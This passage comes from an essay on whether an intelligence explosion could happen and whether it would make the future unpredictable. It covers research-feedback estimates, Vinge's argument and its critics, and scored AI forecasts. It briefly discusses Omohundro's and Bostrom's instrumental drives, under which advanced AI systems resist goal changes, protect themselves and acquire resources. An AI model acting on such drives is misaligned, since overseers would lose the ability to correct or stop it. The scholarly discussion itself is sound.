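An experiment by METR also suggests that buying more AI labour soon stops helping. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. People's earlier improvements had cost about $2,500 in labour for each 1 per cent gain. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but had nearly stopped making progress by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare them to apple pickers who quickly take the low fruit and then can't reach much more. The result comes from a single run on one problem, and a better model might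 find more improvements.

Naam's estimates of how models perform inside AI companies add to the doubt that the feedback is strong enough. If models are reliable only on research tasks that take less than twenty minutes, people still have to do or check most of the work. The effect of capability on research would then be well below 9 per cent per point, and the feedback loop would be far too weak to produce runaway improvement.

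### Narrow and broad capability

The calibration treats capability as a single score, but the loop uses only the abilities that help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. A company could therefore pass the tipping point in the search for algorithms without its models improving any faster at other work.

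The team considers such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Programs can check many improvements to training code within minutes, as they can check software and much of mathematics. Broad capabilities may also require data that better algorithms can't supply. AI could therefore solve famous mathematical problems while progressing slowly in fields where results are harder to check. But narrow gains might also lead to broad ones. A system optimizing only its benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

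A narrow acceleration could also stop by itself. Suppose half the compute in a training run goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it can't. Even if AI reduced the first half to zero, the run would become only twice as efficient. Some processes also have little room to improve. If a piece of chip software already runs at half its maximum possible speed, it can become at most twice as fast.

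### Whether research labour can replace compute

More AI researchers may achieve little if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. In Forethought's 2025 report on a software-driven explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that once AI can fully automate AI research, software progress could plausibly get faster and faster, even with no new hardware. They accept that experiments and training runs would slow this down. But better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power both need, so the same chips could run more and more of them.

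How much it slows progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between labour and compute. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per worker. Suppose labour and compute start equally important, and AI then increases labour a thousandfold while compute stays fixed. Total research effort rises about 330-fold if σ is 2.58, twofold if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is zero.

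Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the answer depends on whether σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is above or below 1. If σ is above 1, compute doesn't stop an explosion, and the question is again whether extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as algorithms improve that human researchers could cause one without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

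They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year. They compared the price of compute with wages and looked at how much research compute each company used per employee.

In the baseline version, σ is 2.58, so labour and compute replace each other easily. Another version instead uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and σ falls to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

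The two versions disagree because they measure the price of research compute differently. In both, wages took a falling share of the companies' research costs. One version uses the price of compute itself, which fell sharply relative to wages. If companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, they must have been using it in place of people. The other uses the price of one near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so fast. If companies spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, they presumably couldn't do without it.

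The second version also casts doubt on Eth and Davidson's way around the bottleneck. Better algorithms make compute go further for experiments and for the final model in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Labour could still overcome this limit if AI researchers learned to predict results in large models from much smaller ones. According to Chan and colleagues, researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at ever larger scales.

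The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. A different ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way.

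A shortage of compute for training could also limit what better algorithms achieve. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which algorithmic efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the progress may therefore have depended on ever larger runs, and it might fade if compute stopped growing. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their employers were paying for large runs. If compute were fixed, people or machines might search for different algorithms.

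### Feedback through money and chips

Better models also earn money, which pays for more chips, which help to train better models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of such loops. It represents a network as a matrix, a table of numbers in which each entry measures how strongly one input speeds up the growth of another. Growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1. Several loops can therefore accelerate growth together even if none could do so alone. Chan and colleagues report the paper's finding that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause explosive growth even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

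Cunningham and colleagues apply this method to AI companies but don't yet estimate the result. Under their formula, if the core loop has a strength of 0.56, the loops through money have to supply the other 0.44 to reach 1. If purchases of training compute were the only such loop, each point on the index would have to raise the company's income by about 7 per cent, with the extra spent on chips. That seems feasible, since the income of AI companies has been growing roughly threefold a year. But investors, not customers, pay for most of what these companies spend, so the growth doesn't show how much money a slightly better model would bring in.

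These loops would also be slower than one that runs through software alone, and local opposition can delay them. In the United States, such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### The case that an explosion is possible

Chan and colleagues make the most prominent case that the loop could soon be strong enough. Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Both companies are trying to automate AI research. The paper doesn't contradict the estimate of 0.56. It cites Cunningham and colleagues for the view that AI has not yet reached the threshold, and adds that newer systems are probably approaching it. Its main calculation is about what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research.

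Their estimate that one company could then run the equivalent of millions of researchers is based on two figures. OpenAI can generate roughly 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and models have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with an allowance for a tenfold error in either direction.

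Chan and colleagues take the strength of the feedback from estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025. These give the ratio λ/β from Jones's model, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, as at the recent pace, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

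These estimates are uncertain. The 90 per cent intervals for the three areas run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes values below the threshold. The average λ is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, whereas most models assume that researchers partly duplicate one another's work. With the same ratio but a λ of 0.8, the tenfold speed-up would take about 28 months instead of 17.

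A more serious problem is that compute grew rapidly over the same years, so gains credited to researchers in the estimates may have come from chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the ratio too high. They also give reasons it might be too low, such as the omission of improvements made after a model's initial training.

Cunningham and colleagues count compute as part of research effort, and their rough value for the return is 1. If AI supplied unlimited labour but compute stayed fixed, a return of 1 might not be enough for an explosion. If labour and compute each account for half of research effort and σ is 1, labour that grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency would cause an explosion only if the return were above 2. The required return falls towards 1 as labour's share rises, or if labour can easily replace compute.

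The companies have most of the data that could narrow the range. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making the companies report how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier first step, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

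## Whether an intelligence explosion would make the future unpredictable

According to step 5, if machines improve themselves far beyond the human level, nobody can predict the outcomes. Speed alone doesn't make outcomes unpredictable. Nothing travels faster than light, yet astronomers can calculate to a tiny fraction of a second when a laser pulse will return from the Moon. Vinge instead based his argument for step 5 on the kind of mind that would be in charge.

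### Vinge's argument

In his 1993 essay, Vinge argues that most animals solve new problems no faster than natural selection does, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine what would happen if they tried something. He expects machines that run such simulations much faster to be as far from us as we are from other animals. He says he can describe the world a month or two after their arrival only by analogy, and he compares it to the rise of humankind.

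His argument has three premises:

1. After an intelligence explosion, minds far greater than ours will make the important decisions and inventions.
2. Those decisions and inventions will determine what the future is like.
3. People cannot foresee what such minds will decide or invent.

He concludes that people cannot foresee what the future will be like.

Part of Vinge's evidence comes from science-fiction writers, who try to imagine in detail what technology will do. They once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead. By 1993, he writes, they felt "an opaque wall across the future", and even stories about interplanetary travel seemed to belong to a time after humans. But a novelist needs characters readers can follow, which takes far more detail than a forecast does.

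The third premise is ambiguous, because "unpredictable" can mean at least five things here:

- A model of progress gives an infinite value and stops working.
- Differences too small to measure lead to very different outcomes.
- A more intelligent agent makes choices that people cannot work out.
- The future depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.
- People could not understand the new world even if someone described it to them.

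In 1998 Hanson edited *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, an online exchange in which 13 of the 34 people he invited commented on Vinge's idea and Vinge replied to each. Bostrom, one of the thirteen, treated unpredictability as a separate claim from rapid progress and superintelligence, and doubted it even if the other two were true. He called it a very strong claim because it means that knowledge of the later world is impossible to get, not just that people lack it now. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that a prediction need not be certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a high probability.

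By that standard, Vinge himself makes several predictions about the world after the singularity. He expects superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and he expects many uses for machines with only human-level ability.

### Infinities and horizons

Vinge agreed in his replies that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was its suggestion that something becomes infinite, which he had never meant. He meant a point where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it.

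A model can give an infinite result for some date without the future becoming unpredictable at that date. The population curve that researchers published in 1960 became infinite in 2026, yet demographers using a different model can forecast next year's world population to within a fraction of a per cent. Tyler concludes more generally in *Against The Singularity* that a broken model is a problem with the model, not an event in the future. Vinge could answer that forecasters need the better model before the event and won't have one in this case, but he would need a reason other than the infinity to think so.

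Tyler also remarks that a limit on prediction is more like an event horizon than a singularity. Even this comparison fails in an important way, because an event horizon prevents observation but leaves prediction mostly intact. It stops signals from getting out of a black hole, but nobody ever receives signals from the future, whether or not machines are improving themselves. Astronomers forecast an eclipse by calculating from what they know today, and physicists can do the same for the inside of a black hole. For example, general relativity implies that a traveller who fell into the black hole at the centre of our galaxy would reach its middle in little more than a minute. The calculation becomes unreliable only very close to the centre.

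### Small causes with large effects

Chaos limits exact forecasts of systems such as the weather, even for a superintelligence with far better instruments. This limit existed before computers, so an intelligence explosion would not create it. An explosion could still make the future harder to predict if it made more of the future depend on tiny differences in starting conditions.

Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* includes unforeseeable outcomes in its definition of the singularity and finds a precedent in an 1873 essay by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. Maxwell used the term "singular points" for situations in which an influence too small to notice determines something important. His examples include a rock loosened by frost on a mountainside, a spark that sets fire to a forest, and a traveller on a watershed who may go down into either of two valleys because of an imperceptible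 deviation.

The start of an explosion could be such a watershed. If each generation of machines passes its goals on to the next, a small difference in how engineers trained the first one might affect everything that follows. Yet Maxwell's traveller knows that he will end up in one of two valleys, and he may have a map of both. Bostrom suggested a similar idea, which he called the track hypothesis, in the 1998 exchange. Superintelligent machines would be able to arrange the world to suit their values, and those values would come from the people who built them. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold and work out where each would lead. Once the world was on one of these tracks, its long-term future would be easier to predict than ours is now.

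Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could give a machine values that nobody intended. This exception is large because, if engineers can't control which values come out of training, forecasters have to consider far more than two outcomes and can't describe most of them.

### The moves of a stronger player

The third premise of Vinge's argument can be true while his conclusion is false. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a game between the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky can't predict either player's moves and can only guess the move that looks best to him. But he can predict that Kasparov will win, because he knows Kasparov is trying to win and believes Kasparov is good enough to do it.

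His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. If there are 20 crossings with three ways to go at each, the friend can choose among about 3.5 billion sequences of turns. The passenger can't predict which one the friend will take, but he is still confident of catching his flight.

As the gap in ability between two chess players grows, the weaker player finds it harder to predict the stronger player's moves but easier to predict the result. By the usual formula for chess ratings, a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91 per cent, and one rated 800 points higher about 99 per cent.

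Moves can be unpredictable without being intelligent. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, notes that you can be very sure of beating an opponent who plays at random, even though nobody can guess his next move.

Chess may make prediction look too easy, though, because the rules define every possible move. Another commenter on the same essay uses a mathematical measure of surprise, in which an event that a forecaster gave probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*). A fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1, and an event with one chance in a thousand has a surprise of about 10. If the forecaster's model left the event out, *p* is zero and the surprise is infinite. The inventor of the computer mouse, for example, might have foreseen other pointing devices but not computers that respond to spoken commands. The commenter expects a superintelligence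 to use concepts that people couldn't even list.

A careful forecaster can avoid the infinity by reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but still won't know what that something is. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, accepts that some agents have more options than people can hold in mind. A strong chess program is like this for a beginner, but only on the board. The beginner knows that it won't knock over the pieces. A superintelligence that could act anywhere in the world would have no such boundary.

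The chess forecast also depends on knowing that Kasparov is trying to win. If he were just as likely to be trying to lose, his skill would give no clue to the result. Very capable machines might likewise get whatever they aimed at, in which case most of the uncertainty about the outcome would be about their aims. A language model's goals are not written down where an engineer can look them up, and several different goals could lead to the same behaviour during training.

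### Proofs that nobody can predict

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims to prove that people cannot consistently predict the exact actions of a system more intelligent than they are, even if they know its goals. If someone could, he argues, that person could make all the same decisions as the system and would therefore be just as intelligent. This contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent.

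The proof applies to a person who predicts every decision unaided. It leaves open whether people could predict most of the decisions, or only the result, as in chess, and Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts can still do better than chance. An engineer with a second copy of the machine could also give it the same input and read off the decision, provided that neither copy makes random choices. She would need only enough intelligence to start a program. Supplying the same input would be the hard part, because a machine at work in the world keeps encountering things that nobody can give the copy in advance.

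The proof also doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. It applies to any system that is even slightly better at something than its user. Chess programs have been unpredictable in Yampolskiy's sense for decades without making the future of chess unpredictable. If step 5 required only this kind of unpredictability, it would have been true long before the tipping point.

Other claims of this kind rely on Turing's theorem that no program can solve the halting problem. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended it from whether programs stop to almost any question about what they compute. These theorems do not by themselves show that nobody can predict what an advanced AI system will do.

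But the theorems show only that every method of prediction fails on some program. A particular program may still be predictable, and engineers do prove things about particular programs. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, do what their specification requires. The proof was possible because the programmers had written the code with it in mind. Nobody trains large neural networks that way. A given network may therefore be too complicated to analyse, but showing this requires evidence about that network, because Turing's theorem doesn't establish it.

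The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with *n* bits of memory and no outside input has only 2ⁿ possible states, so within 2ⁿ steps it must either stop or start repeating itself. An observer could in principle find out which by watching it run. But even 300 bits allow about 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so this would usually take too long. The obstacle for real machines is the amount of computation needed, which varies enormously from one program to another.

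One answer in Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) goes much further, claiming that computer scientists have proved every aspect of the world unpredictable. One of its arguments is that prediction needs a shortcut, and there are too few shortcuts for most processes to have one. This is true if "most" means most logically possible processes. For example, fewer than one in 500 strings of bits has a description ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. But planets, epidemics and the average effects of drugs are not a random sample of logical possibilities, and they have a lot of structure.

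The answer's other argument is that if you could predict your own actions, you could choose to do something else. A machine that read people's forecasts of its behavior could also defy them. It would have a reason to do so if people might use a forecast of its tactics to stop it, but it would gain nothing by defying the forecast that it will pursue its own goals.

### Discoveries nobody has made

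The philosopher Karl Popper gave a different argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict the future course of history because nobody can predict by scientific methods what scientists will discover. His reason was partly logical, since predicting a discovery on good grounds would amount to making it. Anyone who stated in 1940 that DNA is a double helix, and gave good grounds for it, would have discovered the double helix in 1940. Popper also argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. If he was right, this limit would apply to superintelligent machines as well.

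The most serious difficulty for the comparison with chess is that Kasparov can win with pieces that everyone knows, while the machines' success may depend on facts that nobody has found yet. If machines set out to abolish ageing, people may be sure of the goal and of the machines' ability and still not know whether human biology makes it possible.

But Popper himself said that his argument allows some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under certain conditions. People can also sometimes predict how much progress there will be without knowing what the discoveries will be. For decades, chip companies based their plans on Moore's law before their engineers knew how to make the later chips. Popper's argument also applies to every age in which people make discoveries. An intelligence explosion would change only the rate, by fitting a century of discoveries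 into perhaps a decade.

### A world beyond understanding

Vinge's boldest claim is that superhuman minds would be to us as we are to goldfish. If he is right, we couldn't predict what they would do, or understand it even if it were explained to us.

Hanson objected that this assumes no mind can understand one much more intelligent than itself. In his view, goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all. Humans acquired that ability along with language, and it lets them describe minds quite unlike their own. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the exchange, compared a goldfish to a wristwatch, people to a small computer, and superintelligent machines to a large computer. With enough time and storage, the small computer can run the same programs as the large one.

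Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson's view, though he still intuitively disagreed with it. He had even come to find a less extreme picture more plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind is not much deeper than a person's and relies on extraordinarily good intuition.

A computer-generated proof from 2016 gives a small preview of what such a mind might produce. Three computer scientists showed that however someone colours each whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, three numbers of one colour will satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². The proof takes up 200 terabytes, too much for anyone to read, but the result fits in a sentence, a short paper explains the method, and a simple program can check the details. If most superhuman work is like this, people could understand it in outline. It might not be, because the researchers chose this question themselves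 and already had the concepts to state it.

One can also predict behaviour without understanding it. A dog knows when its owner usually comes home without knowing what an office is. The programmer Hal Finney made a similar point about insects in the email discussion that followed Hanson's exchange, a selection of which survives as Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Butterflies avoid large animals, which helps them escape people with nets. Lice and cockroaches thrive around people. None of these insects understands people, but their instincts amount to a model of human behaviour good enough for their purposes.

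The comparison is less comforting than Finney made it sound. Natural selection adapted these insects to people by killing the ones that behaved wrongly, and the comparison leaves out species that died out because they never adapted. A cockroach could not have predicted insecticide from its instincts. People also want to know much more about their future than a cockroach does.

A strange enough world could also make a forecaster's question meaningless. Vinge thought that superhuman minds would copy and merge parts of themselves, so it would no longer be clear where one individual ended and the next began. If workers in 2060 can split into a hundred copies for an afternoon and merge again by evening, the unemployment rate that year may have no correct value. A forecast might also be accurate and still miss everything that mattered. Sullivan imagined an economist recording only a modest rise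 in national income while human beings dissolved into an inhuman soup of thinking abilities.

### What goals, physics and economics would settle

Some facts about the world after an intelligence explosion may not depend on how the machines think, and the firmest of these come from physics. The nearest star after the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so nothing that leaves Earth at the start of 2030 can get there before 2034, whoever designs it. Nielsen suggested looking for more limits of this kind, and pointed out that people can find new ones without new physics. In 1982, for example, researchers used facts known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Vinge had suggested elsewhere that any goal people could state and measure would be attainable after the singularity, but he accepted that Nielsen had found exceptions.

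Other predictions rest on what a machine would need for almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve their own abilities and resist changes to their goals, unless their designers take steps against it. A machine built to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and none if somebody switches it off. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he calls such aims instrumental because they are means to other ends. He adds that people may also be able to predict a machine's behavior if they know what goal its designers gave it, or know that it inherited human motives because engineers made it by copying a brain.

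These predictions hold only for machines that pursue goals consistently and on a large scale. A system designed to finish one analysis of hospital records by Friday would have little reason to gather more resources than the analysis needs. Even where the predictions hold, they leave out most of what people care about. Two machines might both gather all the energy they could, one to cure diseases and the other to calculate digits of pi. Someone who knew only their instrumental goals could not tell them apart until they began to use the energy, and could not predict whether any people would survive.

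Economists might be able to predict more if many machines competed. In *Re: The Singularity*, a 1998 email, Hanson offered his mathematical paper on the colonisation of space as a prediction from first principles about life after the singularity. He predicted that if many groups spread out from Earth, competition would leave the fastest-spreading ones at the frontier, whatever they thought about while they travelled. Clemmensen (1998) called the paper's assumptions reasonable but unsupported, because they concerned the structure and motives of a superintelligence. He had a point, since a single machine with no rivals would face no competitive pressure.

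Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used economics to distinguish two modes of growth. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience to consume limits how much they invest and so sets the rate of return. In a fast mode, new technology would offer such high returns that only the world's total wealth would limit investment. He estimated from trends since 10,000 BC that the world might switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half. The date may well be wrong, but the example shows that someone can forecast how fast a transformed world would grow without knowing what it would produce.

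### Markets and the weather

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist best known for the idea of "smart contracts", questioned whether a singularity would be anything new if it means a point beyond which people can't predict the future. He objected that the stock market and much of the weather would then always be in a singularity, and added that futurists are bad at forecasting anyway.

Defenders of Vinge can reply that markets and the weather are only partly unpredictable. Nobody knows tomorrow's share prices, but shares have usually risen over several decades, and nobody doubts that Moscow will be colder in January than in July. After an intelligence explosion, even the broadest questions might be open, including whether there will be any people. Szabo answered that qualitative surprises have happened before. Hardly anyone in the 1440s foresaw a society in which most people could read. People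 also did not expect such changes at all, whereas believers in the singularity make the ambitious claim that they can predict roughly when the future will become unpredictable.

Intelligence helps make the stock market unpredictable. If traders notice that a share always rises on Fridays, they buy on Thursdays until the pattern disappears. Cleverer traders remove patterns faster. The same traders make other things more predictable, for instance by keeping the price of gold nearly equal in London and New York. In a world full of superintelligent competitors, all exploitable patterns might disappear, while many regularities might remain because nobody could profit from breaking them.

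Tyler goes further than Szabo and argues that forecasting is getting better. People collect more data, build better models and have faster computers, and he thinks these gains outweigh the growing complexity of what they model. If so, the point beyond which the future cannot be predicted would keep receding. Weather forecasting supports him to some extent. Its useful range has grown by about a day every ten years, though chaos will limit it to about two weeks. But meteorologists can test their models against new weather every day, while forecasters of a world run by superintelligent machines have no such record. Tyler gives no measurements to show that progress in other fields would carry over.

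### A wall or a fog

Hanson told Vinge that fog always hides the future and that new kinds of mind might thicken it somewhat, but that he saw no opaque wall ahead. Step 5, as stated, requires prediction to become impossible at a definite point, the tipping point.

A simple model suggests that an intelligence explosion would shorten the period over which forecasts are reliable, but would not make the future unpredictable. Suppose that a forecast fails as soon as a major discovery upsets its assumptions, and that such discoveries arrive at random, once every 20 years on average. A ten-year forecast then has a 61 per cent chance of surviving (e^−0.5). If research speeds up tenfold, and discoveries with it, that chance falls below 1 per cent. But a one-year forecast now has a 61 per cent chance, so the prediction horizon has shrunk in proportion to the speed of research.

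Even growth towards infinity at a definite date needn't make the future suddenly unpredictable before that date. Suppose the discoveries that overturn forecasts come once in 20 years when 20 years are left, once a year when one year is left, and so on. A forecast with a 61 per cent chance of surviving then always covers about 39 per cent of the remaining time, which is about two years when five years are left and 12 days when a month is left. The forecast horizon shrinks steadily and reaches zero only at the date itself.

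The horizon does not change suddenly at the tipping point in either example. Progress begins to speed itself up there, but the growth rate may hardly change at first. If people lost their ability to predict, they would lose it later, and at different times for different questions. Forecasts about particular inventions might fail within months, while forecasts that depend on the speed of light would never fail.

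Whether the future is predictable also depends on who is making the forecast. In *Re: Black Goo*, an email to the discussion list, Bostrom (1997) observed that if "singularity" means the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, it is relative to an observer at a particular moment. It would not occur for him if he found a way to say something meaningful about what comes after, however fast the world was changing. Hutter's insiders and outsiders differ in a similar way, since insiders speed up along with their world and notice nothing unusual.

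Michael Lorrey argued in the discussion among Finney and colleagues that the singularity will always be in the future, because people who improve their own minds as technology advances will see further ahead, as people with the internet already do compared with those who have never used it. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would regard the singularity as a horizon. But he preferred the stronger word "singularity" because he doubted that the person who saw further would still be the same person. He wrote that a child develops from an embryo of four cells, but it would be odd to describe this as the embryo expanding its horizons. Most people may not get the chance to improve themselves, and it would be little comfort to them that someone else can see what is coming.

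### With and without an explosion

An intelligence explosion would not necessarily make the future unpredictable, and other things could also do so. It is easy to describe worlds in which an intelligence explosion occurs without unpredictability, or unpredictability without an intelligence explosion.

Vinge's scenario has both. Suppose several companies set off an intelligence explosion at about the same time, nobody understands what goals their systems acquired in training, and the systems soon discover new physics. Forecasters could still rely on a few limits, such as the speed of light. But they would have no good way to answer most of the questions people would ask, including how long humans would survive.

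An explosion could also be fairly predictable. For example, a single machine with no rivals might improve itself a millionfold and then level off at a limit that physicists had already worked out. If its designers had given it a definite goal and checked that they had succeeded, people could be confident of the outcome without knowing the steps it would take to get there. Nobody knows how to build such a machine today. A predictable outcome could still be bad, as it would be if the machine's goal were to turn the whole planet into computers.

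The future can become unpredictable without an intelligence explosion, as it did after the invention of printing. Sullivan thought something like a singularity had already happened when money, writing and law allowed people to form large companies. Boeing can build a 747 even though no single person fully understands one. Popper's argument would also apply if AI improved only steadily, because merely competent machines would still make discoveries that nobody could foresee.

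Vinge also described a future in which machines never reach the human level. He jokingly proposed a law to explain it, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. A computer a million times faster would then improve software only twice as much as one a thousand times faster. Large software projects would keep failing because they were too complex, and technical progress would level off. People could predict the next century's technology rather well, because it would be much like this century's. They might be no better at predicting politics, since slower progress in computing would not make wars easier to foresee, and Vinge thought it quite plausible that civilisation would destroy itself as weapons of mass destruction spread.

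## How well AI progress has been forecast so far

If foresight fails near the tipping point, forecasts of AI should be getting worse as machines improve. We can roughly check this because people have been publishing predictions with specific dates for more than thirty years.

### Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates

Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a range also quoted in History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a machine that surpassed people in general, and about four years remain until 2030. Machines now beat most experts at some kinds of mathematics but still judge research questions poorly, so Vinge could still turn out right or wrong. Even if he is right, a prediction with a 25-year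 range would be weak evidence that anyone can forecast precisely.

Kurzweil's 2005 book gives more dates. He estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected a supercomputer to reach that level by 2010, and $1,000 to buy as much by about 2020. Supercomputers reached it within two years of his date. In 2020, however, a $700 graphics card performed roughly 3 × 10¹³ ordinary operations per second, so $1,000 bought less than a hundredth of what he had predicted. He also expected brain scans to yield a working model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. They have not, and engineers instead built machines that converse well by training them on text.

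Kurzweil's two best-known dates are still in the future. He expects that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Language models already pass versions that last a few minutes, in which people often take the model for a human. But his bet with the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews and remains open. He predicted the singularity for 2045 and described it as a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability. This prediction is hard to score because he gave no measure of how profound the change must be.

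### Forecasts with scores

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes how AI might automate programming and then reach superintelligence during 2027, and it includes many numerical predictions. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the predictions for 2025 with what happened. It gives each one a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast.

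Overall, progress ran at about 0.65 times the pace the scenario predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, scores were predicted to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. The scenario also gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, while the group now estimates the real lead at two months or less. The group graded its own predictions, and the overall figure depends on how it averaged them. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned compute, and counting every prediction equally would have raised the pace to 0.75. Still, the scenario was fairly good at forecasting what would happen, though poor at forecasting when.

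A larger test involved 421 people who forecast at around the start of 2025 where AI would stand at the end of the year. The results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*:

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
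| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters came close on most of the benchmarks, but they were off by almost half on revenue and expected three times as much public concern as there was. They were not typical of the public or even of AI researchers. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

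Forecasters with more conventional views have done worse. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Late in 2025 it asked how well AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected AI to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the four best earlier models had already solved three between them.

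The panel's next miss is harder to attribute to a small test. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The institute's earlier tournament, in 2022, showed the same bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress and that superforecasters did so most. On average, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad that it achieved in July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

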